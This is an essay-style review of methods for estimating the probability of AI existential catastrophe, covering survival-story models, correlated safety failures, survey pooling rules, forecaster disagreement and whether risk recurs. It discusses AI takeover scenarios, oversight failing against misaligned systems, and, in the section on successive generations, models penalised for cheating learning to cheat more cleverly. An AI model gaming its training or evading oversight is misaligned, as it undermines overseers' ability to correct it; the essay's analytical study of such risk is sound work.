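Cappelen and colleagues say that their approach moves the burden of proof to people who dismiss the risk, who have to explain how humanity will survive. Formally, though, the approach is another premise chain. A 20% chance that humanity bans the research is the same as an 80% chance that it doesn't, and "no ban" could be a step in an argument like Carlsmith's. Cappelen and colleagues note that denying any premise of Leonard Dung's chain produces a survival story. Anyone with consistent beliefs would get the same answer from either approach.

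People's beliefs are rarely that consistent. The table shows the chance of doom for someone who gives every item on a list the same probability, under three ways of writing the list. In the last column, survival requires several things to go right, as it does in Soares's version.

| Probability of each item | Four steps to doom, which must all happen | Four survival stories, any of which is enough | Four conditions for survival, which must all hold |
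|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16% | 41% | 99.8% |
| 50% | 6.25% | 6.25% | 94% |
| 80% | 41% | 0.16% | 59% |

Giving each item a probability of 50% makes doom look unlikely both in a premise chain and in this list of ways to survive. On Soares's kind of list, the same 50% makes doom look almost certain.

When each item is given a 20% chance, the first two lists produce very different results. A sceptic who finds every step towards disaster far-fetched is nearly certain that humanity is safe, while one who finds every rescue far-fetched gives doom a 41% chance. This gap is the best argument for trying both lists. Cappelen and colleagues are right that critics often call stories of destruction speculative without noticing that their own stories of survival are speculative too. But it doesn't follow that optimists bear the burden of proof. As Dung says in his commentary, *Estimating the Probability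 of AI Existential Catastrophe*, neither side can assume that its view is the default.

### Layers that fail together

Cappelen and colleagues call their model "Swiss cheese", after a standard picture of accident prevention in which each layer of protection has holes and an accident happens only when the holes line up. They argue that each story faces separate challenges. The formula doesn't require the challenges to be separate, but people using it can still make Yudkowsky's first error, which is forgetting to condition on the earlier failures.

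Suppose someone considers alignment and oversight one at a time and gives each 50%. They are evenly split on whether researchers will learn to understand what goes on inside AI systems. If researchers do, each story has an 80% chance, and if they don't, each has 20%. Both stories then fail with probability

0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.34

instead of 0.25. Once alignment has failed, this person should be 80% sure that they are in the bad case, and should give oversight only 32%. With 50% for each plateau, the chance of doom is 8.5%, not 6.25%.

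Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. People will probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. He starts from 50% for every survival story and divides oversight equally between methods that need aligned AI and methods that don't. This cuts oversight's chance to 25% and raises the probability of doom to 9.4%. (He calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) Adding a third equal share, for methods that amount to banning the research, cuts oversight's chance to one in six and raises the probability of doom to 10.4%.

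The corrections go in the right direction, but their sizes are arbitrary. They come from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities that a person has no reason to distinguish. Grossi admits that this principle is controversial. If four out of five kinds of oversight didn't need aligned AI, the same principle would give 7.5%. Someone who chose 50% for oversight while imagining a world full of misaligned AI has already made the correction.

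The same problem arises within the last two stories, because developers plan to combine several safety techniques. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten techniques that each have a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail in the same circumstances, it is 10%.

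To see which of these is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai check seven real techniques, such as training a model on human ratings or having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, against seven general ways to fail. These include a sudden jump in what AI can do and developers' unwillingness to make sacrifices for safety. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many of these weaknesses, though not all. Their analysis is theoretical, so it doesn't give a probability that all the techniques fail together, but it makes a figure like one in ten billion very hard to defend.

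Correlation between failures also affects which research is worth doing. Suppose an existing technique fails 10% of the time. A new one that fails 5% of the time, and only when the first one does, leaves a 5% chance that both fail. A much cruder one that fails 20% of the time, independently of the first, leaves a 2% chance.

### When one attempt at safety changes another

Trying to bring about one survival story can make another less likely. Grossi describes a world in which an AI accident leads to a push for a ban and research loses its funding. Somebody eventually gets powerful AI anyway, mostly because AI systems improve themselves. People would then understand it less well than if they had kept working on it, and their oversight methods would be outdated. He thinks something like this happened with nuclear power, where accidents halted research that might have produced safer reactors.

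Suppose that without a campaign for a ban on powerful AI, a ban has a 10% chance, and that if there is no ban, alignment or oversight has a 60% chance of saving humanity. If powerful AI is technically possible, the chance of doom is 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%. Now suppose a campaign raises the chance of a ban to 30%, but lowers the chance of a later rescue to 50% if it fails. The chance of doom is then 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, only one percentage point lower. If the campaign instead delayed AI long enough for safety researchers to catch up, it would raise both the chance of a ban and the chance of rescue without one. Grossi doesn't show whether a failed campaign is more likely to raise or lower the chance of rescue.

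Cappelen and colleagues worry about interference in the other direction. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity.

The formula can handle both cases, because the chance that oversight fails given no ban can be an average over worlds where people tried for a ban and worlds where they didn't. That average doesn't help people decide whether to try. Cappelen and colleagues suggest in a footnote that anyone choosing a strategy should calculate the chance of doom separately for each option.

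### Survival stories missing from the list

Dung thinks the main weakness of the method is that the list of stories may be incomplete. The product is the probability that all the listed stories fail, and

P(all listed stories fail) = P(doom) + P(survival in some way not on the list)

The last term can't be negative, so the product is an upper bound on the chance of doom.

Dung's example is a "multipolar" world with many superhuman AI systems, some or all of them misaligned. No single system can take over because the others would stop it, much as no single human has been able to destroy humanity. Cappelen and colleagues had treated this as an extreme case of oversight. Dung finds that strained, since nobody needs to detect or disable anything. But he cares less about the label than about whether people had such worlds in mind when they estimated the chance that oversight would work. If they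 didn't, their estimate is too low, even if the definition of oversight covers such worlds.

Cappelen and colleagues are willing to add multipolarity as a fifth survival story. If it had a 20% chance of working after the other four had failed, it would lower the moderate optimist's probability of doom from 6.25% to 5%. In their toy model, AI has a 50% chance of being aligned, so humanity has a 50% chance of survival if there is only one superintelligent system. If there are many, half of them are aligned, and if they all bargain peacefully, humanity survives with about half of the world's resources. But the systems might fight, the misaligned ones might be able to kill everyone anyway, or the aligned ones might be weaker.

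The model also assumes that each system turns out aligned or misaligned independently of the others. If they all came from the same flawed training method, there might be no aligned systems to bargain on humanity's behalf. Dung's version would still work in that case if the systems had different goals and couldn't easily cooperate.

An obvious remedy is to add a catch-all, a fifth story that covers every other way of surviving. Dung objects that nobody can estimate the probability of scenarios they can't describe. In Grossi's example, giving the catch-all a 50% chance halves the moderate optimist's chance of doom to 3.1%. If the catch-all turns out to contain four stories, each with a 50% chance, the chance of doom drops to 0.39%. He concludes that we can't justify any number or range for doom, only a figure that depends on what we assume about the catch-all.

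That goes too far, because unknown stories can only lower the total, so an upper bound doesn't need their probabilities. His other worry, that unknown developments might also change the chances of the stories already on the list, is harder to answer, because the bound itself could then be wrong. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a 2026 workshop report, describes the same difficulty across the whole field, where both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters are in dispute.

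Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. The host lists the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, and multiplies together the chances of each one not happening. If the three reasons have chances of 10%, 10% and 5%, the friend has a 77% chance of coming. If a reason the host hadn't thought of accounted for one absence in ten, the chance would fall only to 74%.

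As with Kaufman's website visitors, this works because there are many past cases to go on, but nobody has seen a species live alongside superintelligent AI. People are also bad at foreseeing what a technology will lead to. Grossi mentions that Bell Laboratories at first declined to apply for a patent on the laser because it saw no use for lasers in telephones. The four stories may well cover most of the ways to survive, but the analogy gives little reason to think so. The published responses don't address Grossi's objections.

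### Bounding the risk from both sides

A list of routes to disaster has the opposite weakness. It may leave some out, so the total probability of the listed routes is a lower bound on the chance of doom. Dung proposes using the two lists together:

P(a listed route to doom happens) ≤ P(doom) ≤ P(all listed survival stories fail)

Take the alignment fan, whose upper bound is 21.6%. The lower bound could come from two routes:

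1. Both plateaus fail with probability 0.9 × 0.8, so powerful AI has a 72% chance of arriving.
2. If it does, there is a 30% chance that a misaligned system tries to take over and, if it tries, a 50% chance that it succeeds and destroys humanity. This route has a probability of 0.72 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 10.8%.
3. That leaves a 61.2% chance that powerful AI arrives without destroying humanity in this way. In that case there is a 3% chance that people use it to do so deliberately, which adds 1.8%.

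The chance of doom is therefore between 12.6% and 21.6%. The nine-point gap is the probability of all the futures, good or bad, that fit neither list. Adding a new story to either list narrows it. If the alignment fan decides that a multipolar standoff would save humanity in a quarter of the cases where the other four stories fail, the upper bound drops to 16.2%. A new route to disaster would raise the lower bound.

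Now suppose the same person gave 60% to a takeover attempt and 60% to its success. That route alone would have a probability of 25.9%, above the upper bound of 21.6%. Adding it to the 78.4% chance of survival gives more than 104%, so at least one estimate must be wrong. Averaging the two bounds would only hide the mistake. Both calculations use 72% for the arrival of powerful AI, but the survival stories imply a 30% chance of doom after that, while the takeover route implies at least 36%. The person should reconsider how likely alignment and oversight are to work, or how likely a takeover is.

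Both bounds can be wrong even if they don't cross. If the probability of powerful AI is much higher than 72%, both of the alignment fan's bounds are too low. Dung says that combining the methods avoids blind spots even if a list leaves out important stories. This is true, but combining them doesn't correct bad estimates for the stories on the list. For example, if 90% is too high for each story, the strong optimist's upper bound of 0.01% is too low.

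The two lists also have to describe the same event. Carlsmith's 5.1% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% do not show that the risk is between 5% and 6%, because Carlsmith defines doom more broadly. Some of his 5.1% consists of worlds where people permanently lose power to AI but keep their personal freedom, which Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count as survival. Those worlds would have to be removed from his figure before the two could be combined. His earlier deadline of 2070 is not a problem, because a lower bound for doom by 2070 is also a lower bound for doom within a few thousand years. Even with matching definitions, the two numbers would belong to different people, so if the lower bound exceeded the upper bound, it would show only that those people disagreed.

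## Ranges for each step and forecasters who disagree

Someone who gives a step towards catastrophe a 50% chance may be unsure whether the probability is 10% or 90%. Suppose an AI catastrophe requires two steps, and each is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. If the two values are independent, there are four equally likely combinations, with products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The average is 25% and the median is 9%.

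The chance of catastrophe is the average across the four combinations. Out of 400 possible worlds, 100 for each combination, catastrophe would happen in about 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100, or 25%. About 81 of those 100 are in the quarter of worlds where both values are high, and the median doesn't reflect how dangerous those worlds are.

Using 50% for each step would also have given 25%, so the ranges made no difference to the total. They matter only if the values are linked. For two uncertain probabilities X and Y,

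average of X × Y = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance of X and Y

where the covariance is positive if X and Y tend to be high together. If the two steps always have the same value, the covariance is 0.16, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 41%, halfway between 1% and 81%. If one is always high when the other is low, the covariance is −0.16 and the chance falls to 9%.

### Where the method comes from

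Ranges make a much bigger difference when billions of events share the same unknown probability. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, used this to explain why people see no sign of alien civilisations although the galaxy has many stars. Researchers usually estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying factors such as the fraction of stars with planets and the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. Most use a single best guess for each factor.

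In a simplified example from the paper, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at any one star. If each factor is 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. If each factor could instead be anything from 0 to 0.2, the chance that the galaxy is empty rises to 21%.

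The expected number of civilisations is 100 in both versions. The chance of an empty galaxy changes because all the stars share the same nine unknown factors, so one very low factor can leave every star without a civilisation. Averaging over unknown hazard rates raises the chance of long survival for the same reason, since a low rate means low risk in every century.

Sandberg and colleagues then picked one published guess at random for each factor, multiplied them, and repeated this many times. The resulting estimates of the number of civilisations had an average of 53 million and a median of 100, but 30% were below 1. Someone who takes the literature seriously should therefore not be very surprised if the galaxy is empty.

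### "Dissolving AI Risk"

Alex Bates applied this method to Carlsmith's premises in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). Bates, a health economist, posted the essay on the EA Forum as Froolow for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable fund. The fund put the risk of catastrophe at 15% if people build AGI, and gave 3% as an example of a figure low enough to change its plans. Open Philanthropy later awarded the essay a third prize of $25,000, but noted that the judges did not endorse every conclusion in the winning entries.

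Bates surveyed 42 readers of the EA Forum and two related sites, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates asked about each step on the assumption that somebody builds AGI, with no deadline. The survey covered only AI that escapes human control, so one step requires that nobody deliberately orders an AI to do something catastrophic.

| Step, given the ones before it | Everyone | Experts |
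|---|---|---|
| There are strong incentives to build AGI and use it | 97.2% | 95.1% |
| Aligned AI is at first much harder to build than misaligned AI that looks attractive | 72.8% | 75.6% |
| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% |
| AGI meets situations that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 57.0% | 75.9% |
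| That is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Product of the six steps | 18.7% | 29.6% |
| Direct answer to the whole question | 23.2% | 39.1% |

The simulation picked one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times. About half the products were below 3%, and about 5% of them were 50% or higher. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

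The products bunch at the low end because a high answer can't make up for a very low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% leaves that product unchanged.

The essay's headline figure, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of the odds of all 5,000 products, converted back to a probability. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product. For example, probabilities of 1% and 50% have odds of 1/99 and 1. The square root of their product is about 0.1, which is a probability of 9%, while the ordinary average of the two probabilities is 25.5%.

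### Why 1.6% is not the chance of catastrophe

If the simulated risks describe the worlds humanity might be in, 1.6% is too low to be the chance of catastrophe. The 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points by themselves, and the ordinary average of all the simulated products is about 9.7%.

The Fermi calculation doesn't support the lower figure, because Sandberg and colleagues were estimating the chance that a whole galaxy is empty, which depends on billions of stars that share a probability, while Bates was estimating the chance of one event. If a coin toss decides whether the risk of an event is 1% or 81%, the risk before the toss is the average of the two, 41%, rather than something lower.

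Bates argues that the spread matters more than the choice of average, and that a single figure is a poor guide to strategy. This is partly right. Suppose a precaution would remove the risk completely, but is itself as bad as a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 81%, the average is 41% and the precaution is worth taking. If people could first find out which figure was right, they would take the precaution only at 81%, and their average loss would fall from the equivalent of a 10% chance of catastrophe to 5.5%. The spread therefore shows how much research into the risk is worth, but anyone who has to decide before that research is done should still use the average.

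Bates recommends research into whether humanity could stop an AI that was trying to take over. Opinions on this step vary widely, and those differences account for most of the gap between the experts and the full group. If the probability of this step turned out to be low, the overall probability would be low whatever the other answers were.

However, a simulated world with a low total isn't always safe. Some low totals come from respondents who thought someone probably would order an AI to do something catastrophic. Their answers lower the estimated risk from AI that escapes control by raising the estimated risk from AI that follows orders.

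### Mixing up the respondents

Drawing each step from a different respondent treats people's answers to the steps as independent, which they often aren't. Suppose one person gives all six steps 20% and another gives them all 90%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 0.006% and 53%, which average to 27%. Drawing each step at random from the two people gives an average of 0.55⁶, or 2.8%. Most of the random draws combine low answers for some steps with high answers for others, which neither person did.

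The right figure depends on why the two forecasters disagree. If one of them has a better general picture of AI, the average should be 27%. The first step happening would then be evidence for the pessimist, and should raise the weight on the pessimist's later answers from 50% to 82%. The 2.8% figure would be right only if being right about one step gave no evidence about who was right on the next.

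When commenters raised this problem, Bates multiplied each respondent's six answers together, then pooled the products. The table compares the results with those from the other ways of combining the survey answers.

| How the answers are combined | Risk |
|---|---|
| Pool the direct answers, using the geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |
| Pool each step in the same way, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the average | 17.3% |
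| Mix answers from different people, then take the average | 9.7% |
| Multiply each person's own answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 2.3% |
| Mix answers from different people, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |

Keeping each person's answers together nearly doubles the ordinary average, from 9.7% to 17.3%. Bates found more correlation between the answers than chance would produce, mostly involving the difficulty of alignment, but thought it didn't change the main conclusion. That is reasonable for the claim that most simulated totals are low, but it doesn't justify the 1.6% figure, because changing the type of average makes a much larger difference than the correlation does.

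The table also shows a large inconsistency in the respondents' answers. Under the same pooling rule, their direct estimates of the risk give 23.2%, but the products of each respondent's six answers give 2.3%. Bates describes the two methods as roughly consistent, but that comparison uses the 18.7% obtained by pooling the answers for each step before multiplying. Many respondents' six answers must multiply to much less than the risk they stated directly. We would expect this from Yudkowsky's multiple-stage fallacy, though we can't tell from the survey whether the direct estimates or the products are nearer the truth.

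A few very low answers also have a strong effect. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, as a commenter suggested, raised the geometric mean of odds from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates had already changed answers of 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%, since odds can't be calculated for certainties. If someone who wrote 0% meant 0.1%, using that figure instead of 1% would have lowered the result further.

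Bates repeated the simulation with the experts alone, and again with figures from Carlsmith and ten reviewers of his report. For the second version, Bates set the probability of building AGI to 100% and multiplied the odds of the other answers by 1.5 to bring the total near the Future Fund's. Bates admits that this adjustment has no theoretical basis. In both versions, 35% to 40% of the totals were below 3%. The skew towards low totals therefore doesn't depend on one survey, but the claim that a risk below 3% is more likely than not holds only for the full group.

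### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within one person

Even a perfect survey of best guesses wouldn't show how uncertain each respondent is. Suppose every respondent thinks alignment is equally likely to be very easy, with a 1% chance of failure, or very hard, with a 99% chance. They would all answer 50%, and the simulation would use 50% in every run, even though every respondent was completely unsure which case was true.

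Answers can also vary when people don't really disagree. Bates found that respondents understood "alignment" differently, and that only some accounted for the chance that another disaster would come first. The simulation converts all of this variation into uncertainty about the risk.

Sandberg and colleagues faced the same difficulty with published estimates about alien life. They first used the variation between authors as a stand-in for uncertainty, then made a second set of estimates from what scientists know about each factor. The second set had much wider ranges, particularly for how often life begins. Experts who rely on the same assumptions can agree closely on an estimate even if they have no good reason to trust it.

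A claim such as "there is a 50% chance that the risk is below 3%" is also useful only if the lower risk depends on something people could discover or change, such as whether a training method works on more capable systems. Without that condition, anyone can describe a 10% risk as an even chance of 1% or 19%, or as a 10% chance of certain disaster. In Bates's ranges, the risk depends instead on which respondent the computer happened to pick.

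### Two rules for pooling forecasts

The choice between averaging probabilities and averaging on the scale of odds arises whenever forecasters disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, defends the ordinary average. (Taking the geometric mean of odds is the same as averaging their logarithms, hence the title.)

Its first argument is that the geometric rule can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of A, B and C will happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the others. The geometric mean of odds gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97.4%. Rescaling the three figures would fix this, but the probability of A would then depend on whether anyone had also asked about B and C. The ordinary average gives each outcome a third.

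According to the essay, averaging the probabilities from several experts or models is exactly right when one of them is correct and there is no way to tell which. This average is the mixture used earlier for hazard rates and for arguments that might be unsound.

Defenders of the geometric rule point out that the ordinary average almost ignores very low estimates. If one expert says 10%, the average is about 5% whether the other says 0.1% or one in a trillion. But the second expert might have had good evidence for such a tiny figure. With 10% and 0.1%, the geometric mean of odds is about 1%, and it drops further as the second estimate falls.

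Another advantage of the geometric rule is that it gives the same result whether forecasts are pooled before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose two experts give 1% and 50%, then see evidence that both consider four times as likely if the event will happen as if it won't. Pooling their odds and then multiplying by four gives 29%, and so does updating each expert's forecast first and then pooling. With the ordinary average, pooling first gives 58% and updating first gives 42%.

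However, the new evidence should also affect how much to trust each expert. The 50% forecast implied a higher probability for the evidence than the other forecast did, so the expert who made it should now get more weight. With the weights adjusted, the ordinary average gives 58% whether averaging comes before or after updating. The geometric rule avoids the inconsistency only by keeping the weights equal regardless of the evidence.

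Neither rule is right if the experts have independent evidence. In an example from the essay, two experts start by giving a claim a 50% probability, and each finds separate evidence that lowers their estimate to 25%. The combined estimate should be 10%, below both of theirs. If they had started at 10% and each expert's evidence had raised their estimate to 25%, the combined estimate should be 50%. So the same two forecasts can justify very different combined estimates, depending on what the experts believed before they saw the evidence.

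SimonM, a commenter on the essay, tested two ways of combining forecasts on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The geometric mean of odds had an average squared error of 0.130, compared with 0.138 for the ordinary average (lower is better). Giving more weight to recent forecasts reduced the ordinary average's error to 0.122, a bigger improvement than switching to the geometric mean. Another commenter simulated experts who followed the same stream of evidence but stopped at different times. The geometric mean did better there too, because the experts with more extreme forecasts had usually seen more of the evidence.

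This is decent evidence for using the geometric rule on ordinary forecasting questions, but much weaker evidence for using it on extinction, where nobody can check whether the people with extreme forecasts know more. Suppose nine forecasters give a 10% chance of catastrophe and a tenth gives one in 100 billion. The ordinary average is 9%, while the geometric mean of odds gives 1.1%. If the tenth had said one in a thousand, the geometric mean would have given 6.5%, so one person's choice between two tiny probabilities changes the group's estimate about sixfold.

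The ordinary average has the opposite weakness, because one very high forecast can dominate it. If nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at one in 100 million and the tenth mistakenly says one in ten, the average is 1%, which is far too high. There is good reason to discard the tenth answer here, because anyone can calculate the odds of a lottery. For AI, the ordinary average is better if the forecasters have different pictures of the world and one of them may be roughly right, while the geometric mean is better if low forecasts usually reflect extra knowledge.

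### Superforecasters, experts and the public

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked specialists and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions) to estimate the same risks and try to persuade one another. It also surveyed 912 college graduates. titotal quotes the median answers in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*.

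| Group and question format | Human extinction by 2100 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 6% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 1% | 0.38% |
| College graduates | 5% | 2% |
| College graduates, asked for "1 in X" | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 30 million |

For the last row, the researchers went back to the same sample of graduates. They gave examples of unlikely events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked people to fill in the X. The median estimate for AI fell by a factor of 600,000.

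titotal attributes this to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever number comes to mind first. The examples may have pulled people towards tiny probabilities. But asking for a percentage may pull people upwards, since everyday percentages are rarely below 1%. The test shows that at least one of the two formats produced badly wrong answers without showing which.

The choice of pooling rule matters less than the choice of forecasters. The experts' estimate of 3% is about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The average of the two is 1.7%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.1%. The wording of the question may have a far larger effect than either choice.

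Superforecasters have a record of accurate forecasts, though mostly on questions that resolve within a few years. Experts know more about AI, but people who already worry about it are more likely to choose the field. Bates suspects the same selection effect in the survey, where self-described experts gave a direct estimate of 39.1%, compared with 23.2% for all respondents.

More recent evidence weakens the case for simply trusting the superforecasters. The tournament's participants underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. For example, both groups thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters thought it less likely than the experts did. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

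The risk depends on more than progress in AI. Suppose a superforecaster reached 0.38% by giving powerful AI a 20% chance of arriving this century and giving extinction a 1.9% chance if it does. Raising the chance of arrival to 95% would raise the total to 1.8%, still below the experts' 3%. The missed forecasts are a good reason to revise the chance of arrival, but they don't show who is right about the chance of extinction if powerful AI arrives, which depends on whether people could control such systems.

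### Whether the numbers are too unreliable to use

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of AI existential risk. They contrast AI with risks that forecasters can estimate from past cases or a well-tested theory. Forecasters have neither for extinction caused by AI, so their estimates rest on personal judgement, and nobody can measure how good a forecaster is at judging events like this.

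titotal reaches a similar conclusion, and shows that even a large set of data may not help much. Researchers had catalogued more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found a regular relationship between the number of deaths in an attack and how rare it was. Extending the line to the whole human population gives a three in a billion chance of extinction from terrorism over the next 50 years. But the data cover attacks across about three orders of magnitude, and the extrapolation adds seven more. A slight downward bend in the line would make the answer a thousand times smaller.

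Modesty can also produce large errors. titotal imagines a friend who knows little about volcanoes and is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. To avoid sounding overconfident, the friend says 5%, which is about 700 times the scientific estimate of about one in 14,000. There is no scientific estimate of the chance of AI catastrophe to compare with, but someone who says 5% may be making the same mistake. titotal concludes that such estimates are so uncertain that they are more likely to confuse people than to inform them.

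Supporters of risk modelling answer that governments have to make decisions about AI anyway, and that stated assumptions are easier to criticise. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with five other fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance. All five estimate probabilities for a broad range of risks, but they also require firm guarantees against outcomes society considers unacceptable. Such a guarantee wouldn't depend on anyone's guess about the chance of extinction. But Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that AI developers can't yet give one, because they don't understand the inner workings of their systems well enough.

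*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* concedes much of the objection. Researchers usually check a risk model against actual outcomes, but for catastrophic AI risks those are the outcomes everyone hopes to prevent. Experts at the workshop also worried that detailed models could give a false sense of accuracy. Most existing models assume that their parameters are independent, which the report says is rarely justified. Modelling the links properly takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of parameters. Five parameters have 10 pairs and ten have 45. Carlsmith's six premises have 15, so they would need 15 correlations as well as six probabilities.

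The report recommends using several models with different assumptions and comparing their results. Weather forecasters do this successfully, but they can weight each model by its past accuracy. Nobody can yet weight models of AI catastrophe that way, so any average of them depends on someone's opinion of how good each one is.

The workshop's best reply to the objection is that different decisions need different degrees of accuracy. Two models might disagree greatly about the total damage to expect from AI and still agree on which of three safety measures would prevent the most. A government with a fixed safety budget could use that ranking without trusting either total, but couldn't use it to decide how large the budget should be or whether a system was safe enough to release.

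For those decisions, it can help to ask how low the risk would have to be to change the answer. Suppose a safety measure is worth its cost if the risk of AI extinction is above 0.1%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the experts' 3% are both above that threshold, so a government doesn't have to choose between them. It still has to decide whether to take seriously the one in 30 million that the college graduates gave when the question changed, and it can't settle that with a pooling rule.

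## Whether the danger from AI comes once or keeps returning

Forecasts of AI catastrophe normally cover a fixed period, so even an accurate one leaves the risk after that period unknown. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes this as a personal estimate and notes that he considers current models low-risk. Hubinger worries mostly about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

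A 10% risk over a decade is about 1.05% a year. If the same risk returned every decade, humanity would have a 35% chance of surviving a century (0.9¹⁰) and a 0.003% chance of surviving a millennium (0.9¹⁰⁰). If the danger comes from a single transition that is over within the decade, the chance of survival stays at 90%. The table adds two other ways the risk could continue.

| After a 10% risk in the first decade | Survives 10 years | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years |
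|---|---|---|---|
| No further risk | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Risk halves each decade | 90% | 81% | 81% |
| 10% again every decade | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| Hazard rate keeps rising in proportion to time | 90% | 0.003% | almost 0 |

The ten-year forecast fits every row equally well. Someone who gives the first and third rows a 50% probability each should give humanity a 45% chance of surviving the millennium, and nearly all of that chance comes from the first row.

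The forecast doesn't even determine the size of a one-time risk, because the transition may come later. Suppose someone thinks the transition has a 50% chance of happening within the decade and a 20% chance of killing everyone whenever it happens. Their forecast for the decade is again 10%, but the chance of survival eventually falls to 80%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), AI researchers can also use a 10% estimate as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. An estimate used that way is a poor basis for calculating the risk in later decades.

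### A single transition

Powerful AI might be dangerous only once, because AI systems that shared humanity's goals could protect people from later systems that didn't. If the first systems able to take over had other goals, humanity would not get a second chance. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect any takeover to be irreversible because AI abilities grow much faster than human ones. They note that the economist Charles Jones models the development of such AI as a one-off risk.

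A one-off risk could be very large and still leave a good chance of a long future. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks that if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip. If that were the only danger, humanity would have about a 50% chance of a very long future, the same figure he gave in AGB's thread for lasting a billion years. If each new generation of AI carried the same 50% risk, the chance of surviving ten generations would be 1 in 1,024.

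Growiec and Prettner doubt that one success would be enough. People might discover later that the goals they gave the AI were wrong, or the AI might replace itself with a successor whose goals had shifted. They therefore count two routes to doom:

p(doom) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ + p₁ × p₂ × (1 − p₃) × p₄

Here p₁ is the chance that AI arrives which can do all economically valuable work better than people, and p₂ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions. p₃ is the chance that its goals are wrong from the start. If they are right at first, p₄ is the chance that nobody can correct them when they later need correcting. Setting all four to 50% gives a 12.5% risk from AI that starts with the wrong goals and a 6.25% risk from AI that starts with the right ones, so the second route accounts for a third of the danger. This is still a short, finite list of dangers, so it doesn't imply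 that the risk returns forever.

### A fresh test with each generation

If AI keeps getting stronger, every new generation could bring a new chance of disaster. Vredenburgh points out that each decision to deploy a slightly more advanced system may add very little to the total risk, while together the decisions add a lot. For example, if each of a thousand deployments has an independent 0.01% risk of causing extinction, the total risk is about 9.5%. A regulator who judged the deployments one at a time might never find one dangerous enough to stop.

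Stronger systems also differ from the ones on which developers tested their safety methods. Christiano describes how AI models penalised for cheating during training sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He doesn't think any available fix is reliable yet. This is evidence that success with one generation may not carry over to the next, though it doesn't show that the risk stays the same each time.

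### A slow build-up

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which an abrupt large-scale event destroys humanity or its prospects, from "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. These disruptions could include misinformation, cyberattacks, mass surveillance and job losses from automation. Kasirzadeh argues that researchers usually treat them as social problems, separate from existential risk, and overlook how they might interact.

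Vredenburgh compares this to a financial crisis. Over decades of deregulation, banks kept less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so individual failures didn't lead to stricter rules, and the system withstood shocks until reserves had fallen too far. Suppose AI weakens society similarly and a serious shock comes every decade. Society withstands every shock for the first fifty years, then has a 30% chance of collapsing at each one. Even after surviving those fifty years, it would have only a 17% chance of lasting the century.

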